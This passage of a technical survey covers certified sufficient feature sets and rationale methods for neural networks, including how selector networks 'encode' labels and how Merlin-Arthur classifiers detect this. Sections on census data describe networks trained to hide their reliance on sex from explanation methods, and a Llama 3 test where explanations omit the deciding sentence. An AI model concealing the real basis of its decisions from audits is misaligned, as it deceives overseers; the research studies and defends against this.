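| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 4.2 million | 0.001 | 1,838 s → 1,181 s | 449 → 308 |
| GTSRB | 1,024 | 0.6 million | 0.01 | 23,504 s → 10,235 s | 502 → 231 |

The new method is clearly faster, but it still takes almost three hours on one traffic sign. The greedy algorithm needed about 23 seconds per pixel on GTSRB. At that rate, an 89,401-pixel ImageNet image would take about 24 days, even if the network were no larger.

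On GTSRB, 93% of the features in the certified sets were inside the box around the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors, a method that searches for sufficient sets by sampling. This doesn't show that the network ignores the background, because with a radius of 0.01 the background remains almost unchanged in every completion.

*FAME* reduces the number of queries by dropping many features at once. Features that are irrelevant one by one can matter together. In the three-feature example with the full range, any one feature can be free, but no two can. *FAME* therefore computes an upper bound on how much each free feature could reduce the predicted class's lead over every other class, and drops features as long as the sum of their bounds stays below the lead. Dropping them narrows the remaining problem, so the algorithm computes tighter bounds and tries again. A slower, exact verifier can then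 remove unnecessary features that remain.

With this final step, Boumazouza and colleagues compared *FAME* with VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX, on an Apple M2 Pro computer. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, *FAME* returned sets averaging 114 pixels in 34 seconds, compared with 160 pixels in 57 seconds for VeriX+. For a fully connected network on GTSRB, *FAME* took 9 seconds instead of 56, but its sets were larger, at 333 pixels compared with 313, so the paper's summary that *FAME* consistently gives smaller sets is a little too strong. Both methods return minimal sets, but neither guarantees the smallest possible set. The paper also reports the first such explanations for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, though without a guarantee that they are minimal.

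### Networks that add up their features

For some designs, even the smallest set is within reach. A neural additive model has a separate small network f_i for each feature and adds up their outputs:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n).

The model predicts the positive class if the total f(x) is zero or more. For a positive prediction, let Δ_i be the largest amount by which feature i can lower the total within the allowed region. A set is sufficient exactly when the Δ_i of all free features add up to no more than f(x). Freeing the features with the smallest Δ_i first therefore gives the smallest sufficient set.

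Suppose the total is 1.0 and the four features have Δ values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Freeing the first three uses up 0.9, so the fourth feature alone is sufficient. A greedy search that frees the fourth feature first can't free any other, so it returns the first three, a set that is also minimal but three times as large.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, turn this into an algorithm. A verifier narrows down each Δ_i only until the order of the features is clear, which takes relatively little computation because each small network has a single input. The algorithm then uses binary search to find the number of features to free, which for 30 features takes about 5 queries to the full model instead of 30. The table gives the average number of features in the set, with the time in brackets, for one medical and two credit datasets.

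| Dataset | Smallest set | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 (36 s) | 16.6 (635 s) | 16.3 (637 s) |
| CREDIT | 3.8 (133 s) | 12.4 (474 s) | 3.8 (408 s) |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 (318 s) | 15.6 (146 s) | 9.5 (250 s) |

The smallest sufficient set can't be larger than a greedy one, so comparing their sizes only shows how much larger the greedy set is. On CREDIT, a good feature order removed almost all of that difference. On HELOC, the new algorithm was slower than both greedy searches.

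The same study shows why proofs are worthwhile even for such simple models. Replacing each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples took only 5 to 7 seconds per prediction, but a verifier could confirm just 31% of the resulting sets on CREDIT and 25% on HELOC. Samples can miss a narrow dip in one of the functions f_i, and a single dip can change the prediction.

The main disadvantage of additive models is that no feature can change the effect of another. For example, an additive classifier can add one fixed amount for a dark lesion and another for older age, but it cannot give the dark lesion more weight in an older patient. Refaeli and colleagues prove that when a model also includes terms for groups of features, finding the smallest robust set is Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even if group size is bounded by a constant.

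They also describe two ways around this. The first works if the groups fall into small clusters that share no features. The algorithm treats each cluster as one unit and still finds the smallest sufficient set. On each of nine tabular datasets, these sets were smaller on average than those found by greedy search. On German Credit, for instance, they contained 31% of the features, compared with 55% and 66% for two greedy searches.

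The second way is to use a stricter test than sufficiency, one that lets the same free feature take different values in different terms. Suppose x₂ is free and appears in two terms, which are −2 and 3 when x₂ is 0, and 3 and −2 when x₂ is 1. The total is 1 in both cases, so the other features are sufficient. But the stricter test also allows the impossible combination of −2 and −2, which totals −4, so the set fails. Any set that passes the stricter test is sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary. In the experiments, this approach was faster than both greedy searches on eight of the nine datasets but gave the smallest sets on only four.

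These methods require developers to choose an additive model before training, so they don't help with an existing network of another design. Models in which only a few features interact are also a poor fit for images and text. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* states that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

### Training a network to name its own sufficient set

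In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues avoid the search altogether. Their method, Sufficient Subset Training, gives a network a second output with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features whose number is at least 0.5 form the proposed set S. During training, the network processes each input twice, first in full and then with the features outside S replaced. The training minimizes

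L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card,

where L_pred penalizes wrong predictions on the full input, L_faith penalizes a different prediction on the second pass, and L_card penalizes large sets. The weights λ and ξ set the balance between these goals.

The replacement can follow any of the three forms of sufficiency. For the robust form, training uses an adversarial attack. The attack starts from a random completion within the region and adjusts it step by step to try to change the prediction. The image experiments used ten steps and a radius of 0.12.

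| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the set | 1.4% | 13.0% | 0.5% |
| Sets that withstood the attack | 99.3% | 90.4% | 80.9% |
| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | +0.15 | −1.96 | −4.7 |

Once the network was trained, producing a set on ImageNet took about 0.0001 seconds, compared with 262 seconds for the SIS search on an ordinary network. Training took about four times as long as usual.

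But Sufficient Subset Training doesn't prove that any of these sets is sufficient. The attacks found counterexamples for 19% of the ImageNet sets, so at least that share is not sufficient in the robust sense. The other sets may also have counterexamples that ten steps from one starting point didn't find. The true share of sufficient sets can therefore be lower than the figure in the table, but not higher.

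Far more sets may withstand an attack than can be proved sufficient. On MNIST, 98% of SIS sets withstood the attack in this study at a radius of 0.12. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, a verifier confirmed only 22% of SIS sets on MNIST, at the much smaller radius of 0.01. The two studies used different networks, and a verifier may fail to confirm a set that is sufficient, so these figures give only a rough comparison.

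The trained sets are also specific to the kind of completion used in training. The MNIST sets from robust training contain about 11 pixels on average. When Bassan and colleagues set all other pixels to black, only 11.8% of these sets preserved the prediction, probably because robust training changes the other pixels by at most 0.12, which leaves the rest of the digit visible.

A trained network could propose a set of features, and a verifier could then check whether the set is sufficient with one query, instead of one query per feature. This may well be feasible for the MNIST network, which has only two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units. For the ImageNet network, a ResNet-50, the attack is the more realistic test for now.

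## Is it enough that the predictor sees only the selected features?

Sufficient Subset Training lets the network use the whole input for its prediction, so the set of features it proposes still has to pass a sufficiency test. An older design seems to make that test unnecessary by dividing the classifier into two networks. A selector receives the whole input and chooses some of its features, called the rationale. A predictor receives only the rationale and outputs the class.

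Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, proposed this design for text. For a text x with label y, the selector outputs a mask z, which is 1 for every word it keeps and 0 for every word it hides. Training adjusts both networks together to minimize the average of

‖pred(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|,

where pred(z, x) is the predictor's output for the visible words. The first term penalizes wrong predictions, the second long rationales, and the third rationales made of scattered words. The training data contain no example rationales.

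The test used beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. To predict the appearance rating, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96% of those came from sentences about appearance. The share was 95% for smell and 80% for palate. A comparison model that gives each word an "attention" weight reached 81% for appearance, 88% for smell and 65% for palate when selecting about the same number of words.

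This design is attractive because it offers certification of exclusion, a guarantee that input the selector leaves out cannot contribute to the prediction (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, citing Yu and colleagues, 2021). The guarantee holds for the predictor without a search or a verifier, because the predictor sees only the selected features. But the selector sees the whole input, so the features it leaves out can still affect the prediction by influencing which ones it chooses.

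### A code made of positions

Suppose the top left and top right pixels are black in every photograph of a lesion, and the lesion itself always reveals the diagnosis. The selector can pass only one pixel to the predictor. It passes the left one if the lesion is malignant and the right one if it is benign, and the predictor has learned this code.

| Lesion | Pixel passed on | Value | Prediction | Chance of malignancy given the value | Chance of malignancy given the value and the choice |
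|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| malignant | left | black | malignant | 50% | 100% |
| benign | right | black | benign | 50% | 0% |

The accuracy is 100%, although both pixels have the same value in every photograph and carry no information. In this situation, called encoding, the predictor gets the label from the selector's choice of features rather than from their values.

Certification of exclusion still holds here, since the lesion never reaches the predictor. But the left pixel is not sufficient for the two networks together. If someone keeps that pixel and replaces the malignant lesion with a benign one, the selector sends the predictor the right pixel instead, and the prediction changes. A sufficiency certificate for this kind of classifier must therefore cover both the selector and the predictor.

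*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) argues that, in general, a powerful enough selector can make the prediction itself and pass it to the predictor in coded form. To check that the selector only collects evidence, one would have to interpret it, which is the problem the design was supposed to solve.

Encoding also happens in practice. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X, a method that learns a selector and a predictor together, on MNIST's handwritten digits. With one pixel per image, it was 96.0% accurate, compared with 97.8% for a network that used all 784. In the examples they show, the pixel's position conveys the digit.

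They also prove that the training objective rewards this. If the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalizes every additional feature, then the best possible pair of networks passes on at most one feature per input. The proof relies on counting masks. With 784 pixels, 785 masks show at most one pixel, far more than the ten needed to give each digit its own mask. Such a code already allows perfect predictions, so a longer rationale only increases the penalty.

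Masks can also encode probabilities when the input leaves doubt about the label. In the earlier example with a ruler and a lesion pattern, the chance of malignancy had four values, so four pixel positions would be enough to convey it exactly. An MNIST image has more than 300,000 masks that show at most two pixels.

The lemma describes the optimum, which training may not reach. The beer rationales, for example, were mostly relevant text, though a word from the right sentence can also be part of a code. On MNIST, a related method called INVASE chose much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimization. That explanation isn't very reassuring, because better optimization could lead to more encoding.

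Preferring short rationales makes the problem worse. For each method, Jethani and colleagues used the setting with the fewest features whose accuracy stayed within 5% of the full network's. This can make explanations easier to read, but it also favors methods that encode the prediction in their choice of features, because they can stay accurate with very few features.

### Features that decide which others matter

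A selector can also choose features whose values are informative and still hide part of the evidence. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. A heart scan is informative if a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if the test is normal. A selector can read the troponin value and pass on only the relevant image. The predictor can infer the troponin result from the type of image, so it doesn't need the value.

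Jethani and colleagues call troponin a control flow feature, and prove that the best pair of networks leaves such features out if each possible value leads to a different set of other features. They tested this on three artificial datasets with 11 features, where the sign of the last feature determines which of two groups of features affects the label. The last feature therefore matters for every input, but L2X selected it for only 24–62% of inputs and INVASE for 38–47%. According to their proof, the rates should have been zero. They attribute the nonzero rates to incomplete training and, for L2X, to a limit on the number of features that was loose enough to include it without penalty.

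### What the shape of a mask reveals

The same leak can affect tests of explanations that have no selector network. One such test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest in each training and test picture, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how far accuracy falls. A large fall is supposed to mean that the method found the important pixels.

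Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, so ROAR cuts it out. The new network can then read the answer from the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so the explanation gets a bad score.

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured how much the masks alone reveal about a picture's class. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks from eight explanation methods, without any pixel values. With the masks of one method, the network classified almost 80% of the pictures correctly, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

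Their analysis uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Write C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the picture after removal and filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information that the pixel values add to the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask itself. The third is the information that the mask would still add to the filled picture. If a fixed color fills the holes, the picture reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all the mask's information.

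Rong and colleagues therefore fill the holes so that they are hard to find. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors plus a little noise. This makes the results more consistent. Removing the most important pixels first should favor the same explanation methods as removing the least important first. With a fixed color, the two rankings were unrelated (a correlation of −0.01), but with the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also made little difference to the rankings after this change, so they left it out of their test, ROAD, which takes 33 seconds per explanation method instead of 65 minutes.

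ROAD reduces the leak but does not remove it, since a network can still detect some of the filled pixels. It also relies on neighboring pixels being similar, so it works only for images, as Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*. They also argue that if either of two pixels is enough to tell two classes apart, neither ROAR nor ROAD can show whether a method ranked them in the right order, because accuracy falls only after both are removed.

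Leakage this large makes it more plausible that the retrained networks in *Overinterpretation* learned partly from which pixels were visible. The hidden pixels were set to zero, which makes the mask easy to recover, and its shape could have revealed the prediction of the first network, which had selected the pixels.

This is an inference, because neither study tested it. The masks in the two studies came from different methods, and those in *Overinterpretation* may contain less information about the class. Training a network on those masks alone, with a 1 for each selected pixel and a 0 for every other pixel, would test this directly. The leak would affect the claim that the selected pixels' values are informative about the label, but not the finding that those pixels are sufficient for the first network.

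### Correlations that the selection creates

Liu and colleagues emphasize that encoding doesn't require a shortcut in the data. Suppose every beer review contains both a period and a comma, so neither helps predict the rating. Early in training, the selector happens to select the period in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones, and the comma in the rest. If the two classes are equally common, a review whose period is selected has a 60% chance of being positive. The predictor learns this, which rewards the selector for choosing the period in positive reviews even more often. The correlation may grow until the selected mark reveals the label. Liu and colleagues show a trained model that selected only a period from a positive review, though they describe the example as cherry-picked.

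In their main experiment, which used reviews of beer aroma, Liu and colleagues removed accuracy from the selector's training goal, so that it passed on about 10% of each text more or less at random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached a training accuracy of about 95%, but one trained on full texts classified only about 58% of the same fragments correctly. They conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns.

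The 95% is not a good measure of encoding, though, because the predictor did poorly on validation texts, and a code shared by the two networks should work on new reviews too. This selector also had no incentive to convey the label, so the predictor may have memorized its training fragments. Liu and colleagues link the poor validation accuracy to overfitting. The 58% may also be too low, since the other predictor had never been trained on fragments. The experiment does show that high training accuracy is not evidence of a meaningful rationale.

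Their remedy provides better evidence. It adds a third network, the attacker, which also selects words but tries to make the predictor output the wrong class. If the predictor treats a period as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can pass on the period from a negative one. If the predictor relies on real praise, the attacker will often find none in a negative review. Training alternates between two steps:

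1. The attacker learns to select words that change the prediction to the wrong class.
2. The selector and predictor learn as usual, but the predictor also learns to output equal probabilities for the attacker's selections.

The attacker succeeded very often against ordinary selector-predictor models, which suggests that these models had learned patterns that also occur in the opposite class. With the second step, the attacker's success rate fell to around 50%, about the level of random classification.

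A negative review can also contain real praise, and the attacker will then teach the predictor to ignore it. Liu and colleagues calculate how much this matters. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews from which the selector takes a phrase, and P₂ the share of negative reviews from which the attacker takes it. The predictor's confidence that the phrase is positive settles at

(P₁ + P₂/2) / (P₁ + P₂).

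This is 1 if the phrase never occurs in negative reviews and 0.75 if P₁ and P₂ are equal, so the predictor still classifies real praise as positive.

But the formula also applies to a period that occurs in every review. With P₁ = P₂ = 1, the predictor's confidence is again 0.75, and the code still works. The attacker therefore makes a code less rewarding than evidence found mostly in one class, but doesn't rule it out. The fall in the attack success rate suggests that training usually avoided such a code.

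The remedy also brought the rationales closer to those people marked. In nine settings with beer reviews, the F1 score, which combines the precision and recall of the selected words, rose by 0.9 to 9.0 points. All the text experiments used a single random seed, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

### An evaluator that never learns the code

Another approach is to judge the selections with a model that could not have learned a code, such as Jethani and colleagues' EVAL-X. During its training, each feature is hidden independently with probability 1/2, so the mask carries no information about the label. Like other models trained on masked inputs and true labels, EVAL-X approximates P(Y | X_S). It then classifies each input using only the selected features, and accuracy well below the predictor's is a sign of encoding.

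REAL-X uses the same idea to train the selector. Its predictor learns only from random masks, and the selector learns to choose a few features that let this predictor get the label right. BASE-X is a control that is like REAL-X but trains both networks together. The table shows the results on MNIST.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections |
|---|---|---|
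| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

EVAL-X is barely better than random guessing at classifying the ten digits from L2X's selections. On the task of recognizing an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, with guessing at about 50%. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

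The evaluator's estimates are less certain for very small selections. When a coin toss decides whether each of 784 pixels is visible, about half are visible, and a mask with a single visible pixel almost never occurs. EVAL-X therefore has to extrapolate when scoring L2X's selections. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X's results were close to those of separate models trained for every possible set, but they made this comparison on the artificial data with 11 features, where random masks cover all 2,048 sets. The low score for L2X is still plausible, because one background pixel can hardly identify a digit.

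A high score from EVAL-X is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, selected words from movie reviews based only on a classifier's predicted label. If the prediction was "positive", they selected the words in the review most typical of positive reviews in the training data. Given ten of these words, EVAL-X was 83.7% accurate, and given 100, it nearly matched the classifier's 92.5%.

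Hsia and colleagues see this as a failure of EVAL-X, since the selections encode the prediction. However, the selected words are real evidence about the label, and EVAL-X is designed to measure such evidence. The score can't show that the classifier relied on those words. Their second method is harder to defend. It queries the evaluator and selects any one word for which the evaluator outputs the desired label. With this direct access, the method achieves a score that exactly matches the classifier's accuracy, even if the word has little to do with the review's verdict.

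### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn the idea into a formula. A selector encodes if, for selections that occur with more than zero probability,

P(Y | X_S = x_S, the selector chose S) ≠ P(Y | X_S = x_S).

In the example with two black pixels, the left side is 100% or 0% and the right side is 50%. A selector that always chooses the same features can't encode, because its choice gives no information. A selector also can't encode if its selection is sufficient for the label at every input, because the choice then adds no information about the label.

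The definition also covers less obvious cases, such as the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A selector can use "not great" to determine that the review is negative, then pass "terrible" to the predictor because it is a stronger sign of a negative review, even though it describes the day. The word itself is informative, and the fact that it was selected gives further information about the label.

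One of their examples shows why an evaluator can miss encoding. Three features a, b and c are independent fair coin tosses with values 0 and 1. The label equals a with 90% probability if c = 1, and equals b with the same probability if c = 0. A selector that may choose only one feature chooses a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. Someone who knows only the value of a should expect the label to match it 70% of the time, the average of 90% and 50%. Knowing that the selector chose a raises this to 90%, because the choice reveals that c = 1, so the selector encodes c.

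The table compares this selector with three others. The log score is the average logarithm of the probability that an ideal EVAL-X assigns to the true label, and higher is better.

| Selection | Encodes? | Accuracy of EVAL-X | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, with a or b as appropriate | no | 90% | −0.33 |
| a or b as appropriate, without c | yes | 90% | −0.44 |
| always a | no | 70% | −0.61 |
| always c | no | 50% | −0.69 |

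Accuracy doesn't reveal the encoding, because a 70% chance and a 90% chance lead to the same guess. The encoding selector's log score is slightly lower than the best selector's but higher than those of the other two. Puli and colleagues prove that, in general, a selection with the best possible EVAL-X log score never encodes, but an encoding selection can score higher than one that doesn't encode. This matters in practice because a limit on the number of features can make the best score unattainable. ROAR does worse in this example, giving the encoding selector the best possible score because the features left after removal carry no information about the label.

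The same weakness affects REAL-X. Jethani and colleagues state that its predictor can't make accurate predictions from selections that leave out control flow features, and on their artificial data REAL-X selected the control flow feature every time. But in Puli and colleagues' simulations, when REAL-X was limited to one feature, it made the same kind of encoding choice as in the coin example on at least 80% of inputs. It did so on every input when the data were pictures made of four patches, where a color determined which of two animal photographs set the label.

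A penalty on each feature can have the same effect as a fixed limit. In the coin example, adding c raises the log score by about 0.12, so REAL-X does better without c if the penalty per feature is larger than that. Training the predictor on random masks prevents arbitrary codes such as the two black pixels, but not this kind of encoding.

Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X log score:

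STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · (average of I(E_S; Y | X_S = x_S)),

where E_S records whether the selector chose S. The information term is zero exactly when the selector doesn't encode. In the coin example, it is about 0.10 for the encoding selector. With α = 20, the value used in the experiments, the score falls from −0.44 to about −2.5, well below the other three.

A large enough α provably ranks any selection that does not encode above any that does, but how large α must be depends on the two selections being compared. Both terms must also be estimated with trained models. If α is large, a small error in the information term can give a non-encoding selection a bad score. If α is small, some encoding selections will still score well.

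They also used STRIPE-X to test explanations from the language model Llama 3. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the movie, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. The prompt asked for the sentiment and all the words it was based on. For more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 selected the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

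A selection that doesn't encode can still consist of a shortcut. In the earlier example where the ruler agrees with the label 95% of the time, a selector that always selects the ruler doesn't encode, and EVAL-X would correctly report an accuracy of 95%. The ruler's value is informative in those data, but none of these tests can show whether it will stay informative at another clinic.

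## Can an adversarial selector guarantee informative features?

Evaluators such as EVAL-X detect encoding by estimating how much the selected features reveal about the label, but this estimate can be wrong. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) avoid the estimate in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* by adding a selector that tries to mislead the predictor. They prove that if the predictor does well with the helpful selector and resists the misleading one, the helpful selector's features must be informative on average. The proof also depends on two quantities that are hard to measure.

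The names come from interactive proofs, a topic in complexity theory in which a verifier decides whether to believe a prover. Arthur is the predictor. Merlin chooses features to lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana chooses features to lead him to the wrong one. Arthur sees only a selection (the chosen features and their values) and does not know who sent it. He can also answer "don't know".

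Suppose the task is to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both classes, so neither is evidence. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can still use them as a code, with a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Adding Morgana breaks the code in four steps:

1. From a picture of a boat, Morgana sends a patch of sky, and Arthur answers "island". A patch of sea from a picture of an island works the same way.
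2. Training penalizes these errors, so Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both patches.
3. Merlin's patches of sea and sky now fail too, so training pushes Merlin toward other selections.
4. Merlin starts to send part of the boat or the island itself. Morgana can't find a piece of a boat in a picture without one, so Arthur can accept this evidence.

Morgana can also expose the subtler encoding in the earlier coin example, where c determines whether a or b sets the label. Suppose the label now always equals the relevant coin. If Merlin passes a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, Arthur can repeat the value he receives and always be right, although a alone matches the label only 75% of the time. But in the half of all inputs where a and b differ, Morgana can make Arthur answer wrongly by passing the irrelevant coin.

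### From two error rates to a guarantee

The theorem starts from two error rates that anyone with labeled test data can measure:

- The completeness error ε_c is the share of inputs for which Arthur doesn't name the right class from Merlin's selection.
- The soundness error ε_s is the share of inputs for which Arthur names the wrong class from Morgana's selection.

The completeness and soundness errors are each measured on the class where that error is more common. "Don't know" counts as a completeness error but not a soundness error.

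The guarantee itself concerns average precision. Write c(x) for the class of an input x and M(y) for Merlin's selection from an input y. Then

Pr(M) = average over y of P(c(x) = c(y) | x contains M(y)).

Average precision is the average, over random inputs, of the share of all inputs containing Merlin's selected features with the same values that belong to the same class as the original input. For the sea and sky code, it is 0.5. Merlin can't raise it by using a code, because it counts every input that contains the selection, including those from which Merlin would have chosen something else. If the average precision is 1, Merlin's selections are sufficient for the label.

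The relative success rate α compares the two selectors. Consider all inputs that contain a selection with which Merlin convinces Arthur of a class. α is Morgana's rate of convincing Arthur of that class on such inputs from the other class, divided by Merlin's rate on such inputs from the class itself. Again, the worse of the two classes counts. The asymmetric feature correlation κ measures how differently a group of selections can be spread over the two classes. With B for the ratio of the more common class to the less common one, the main theorem is

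Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

For balanced classes (B = 1), the argument is roughly as follows:

1. Merlin's successful selections for a class, taken as a group, occur in at least a share 1 − ε_c of that class.
2. They can't be common in the other class, because Morgana would find them there and mislead Arthur. The ratio of their share in the other class to their share in the right class is at most ε_s / (α(1 − ε_c)).
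3. An individual selection can be weaker evidence than the whole group, but on average this raises the ratio by a factor of at most κ.
4. Converting the ratio into a probability gives the fraction in the formula. The separate ε_c covers the inputs on which Merlin fails.

Wäldchen and colleagues also use precision to derive a lower bound on information. On average, a selection provides at least H(c) − H_b(Pr(M)) bits of information about the class. Here H(c) is the uncertainty about the class beforehand, which is one bit if the classes are balanced, and H_b is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. The table shows both guarantees for a completeness error of 0.05, a soundness error of 0.02, α = 1 and balanced classes.

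| κ | Average precision, at least | Information, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 bits |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.23 bits |
| 50 | 0.44 | none |

A guaranteed precision of 0.44 is worthless here, since a selection that reveals nothing has a precision of 0.5. With balanced classes, κ and α affect the guarantee only through the ratio κ/α, so a Morgana with α = 0.1 weakens it as much as κ = 10.

The guarantee also holds only on average. With a precision of 0.93, the theory ensures that about 65% of selections have a precision of at least 0.8, but it doesn't show which ones. It therefore can't certify that the selection from a particular photograph is sufficient for the label.

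### Fish and fruit

An artificial dataset of 14 pictures shows why the theorem needs κ. There are six different fish and six different fruits.

| Pictures | Class | Merlin sends | Arthur answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| six, with one fish each | A | the fish | A |
| one, with all six fruits | A | a fruit | B (wrong) |
| six, with one fruit each | B | the fruit | B |
| one, with all six fish | B | a fish | A (wrong) |

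Arthur treats any fish as proof of class A and any fruit as proof of class B. This strategy fails only on the two crowded pictures, which are also the only ones where Morgana can mislead Arthur, so both error rates are 1/7. But each individual fish and each individual fruit appears in one picture of each class, so the average precision is 0.5 and the selections are uninformative.

The fish are spread over six pictures in class A but concentrated in one picture in class B. For a group F of selections and a selection z in it, the definition of κ uses the ratio

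The ratio compares how likely z is to appear in the other class and in this class, among inputs that contain something from F: P(x contains z | x is in the other class and contains something from F) / P(x contains z | x is in this class and contains something from F).

For class A and any fish, the ratio is 1 divided by 1/6, which is 6. For a given group and class, we can average the largest such ratio available in each input. The highest such average over all groups and classes is κ, which is also 6 here.

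Assuming κ = 1, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.71 on precision, which is wrong because the true precision is 0.5. With κ = 6, the bound is 0.36, which is correct but too low to be useful. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, both error rates are 1% and assuming κ = 1 gives a bound of 0.98, but the true precision is still 0.5. Low error rates alone therefore don't show that Merlin's selections are informative.

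Wäldchen and colleagues prove another theorem that avoids κ by leaving out some of the data. If the best possible Arthur fails on at most a share ε of inputs, even against a perfect Morgana, then Merlin's selections completely determine the class on some part of the data that covers at least 1 − ε of it. In the example, that part consists of the 12 pictures with a single fish or fruit. The theorem does not guarantee anything about how informative the selections are when the crowded pictures are included.

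### Hiding the reason for a decision

One experiment tests whether Merlin can hide the real reason for a decision. The data are census records, and the class to predict is the person's sex, as if an employer accepted only men. Sex is also one of the features. Merlin may pass one feature per record and, in some versions, is penalized for passing sex. Wäldchen and colleagues first removed marital status and relationship, which are closely linked to sex.

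| Weight on soundness in training | Penalty for passing sex | Merlin passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | sex | high accuracy |
| 0 | 3.5 | education for men, working hours for women | high accuracy |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | sex | high accuracy |
| 0.67 | 10 | other features | accuracy of 0.45 |

The second row shows encoding, which Morgana can exploit by passing a man's working hours or a woman's education. In the last two rows, training weights soundness heavily enough to keep it at 90% or more, and Merlin can no longer convey sex while hiding it.

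Wäldchen and colleagues consider 0.45 close to chance and conclude that the discrimination has stopped. The comparison with chance is a little misleading because Arthur can answer "don't know", which counts as wrong. If Arthur were right about 45% of people and abstained on the rest, the decisions would still depend heavily on sex.

When the team put the marital status and relationship features back, Merlin avoided the sex feature and still reached 71%, mostly by passing the relationship feature. Relationship is informative about sex, so this result is consistent with the theory. For the same reason, the bound doesn't exclude shortcuts already in the data.

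Ordinary explanation methods did worse on a similar test. For each of six methods, the team trained a new network to predict sex while keeping that method's importance score for sex low. Every network was more than 98% accurate, and none of the methods strongly highlighted sex. A network that didn't have sex as an input reached only 75%, so the manipulated networks must have used that input.

### Checking the bound on handwritten digits

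Testing the bound requires the true precision, which is rarely available because a selection large enough to reveal the class may occur in only one image of a dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues used MNIST, whose digits are simple enough for small selections to recur. They took two pairs of digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, and counted the images that shared each selection. One selection from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s. This is a small sample, and all 13 would be 4s about 5% of the time even if the selection's precision were only 0.8, but averaging over many selections reduces this sampling error.

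The bound stayed below the measured precision in every setup. It was close to the measured value for large masks but fell sharply for very small ones. One reason is that with only a few pixels, Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two digits. The bound uses the error rate of the worse class, so it drops even if the other digit is still recognizable.

The bound was also too pessimistic when a neural network played Merlin and an optimization algorithm played Morgana. The network had to apply what it had learned to new images, while the algorithm could search each test image directly.

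In a separate experiment with five digits, the team trained Merlin and Arthur without Morgana. The classification error stayed low even when the selected pixels revealed little about the digit, so Merlin and Arthur must have been using a code. When training included Morgana, the code disappeared and the error rose for small masks.

The optimization algorithm that plays Merlin needs the correct class as input, because it searches for the pixels that maximize Arthur's confidence in that class. Its completeness therefore doesn't measure the accuracy that Merlin and Arthur would reach on new, unlabeled images. This matters less for an audit of past decisions, where the class is known.

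### Can anyone check the assumptions?

Nobody can currently calculate κ for a realistic dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is at most the largest number of possible selections in one input, but this limit is usually too high to be useful. If Merlin may choose one square patch of a fixed size from an MNIST image, the limit is up to 784, one for each possible position. With κ = 784 and a completeness error of 0.05, guaranteeing a precision of 0.9 would require Morgana to succeed on no more than about 1 in 16,000 images, and MNIST's 10,000 test images are too few to verify a rate that low. If Merlin may choose any set of pixels, the limit is 2⁷⁸⁴.

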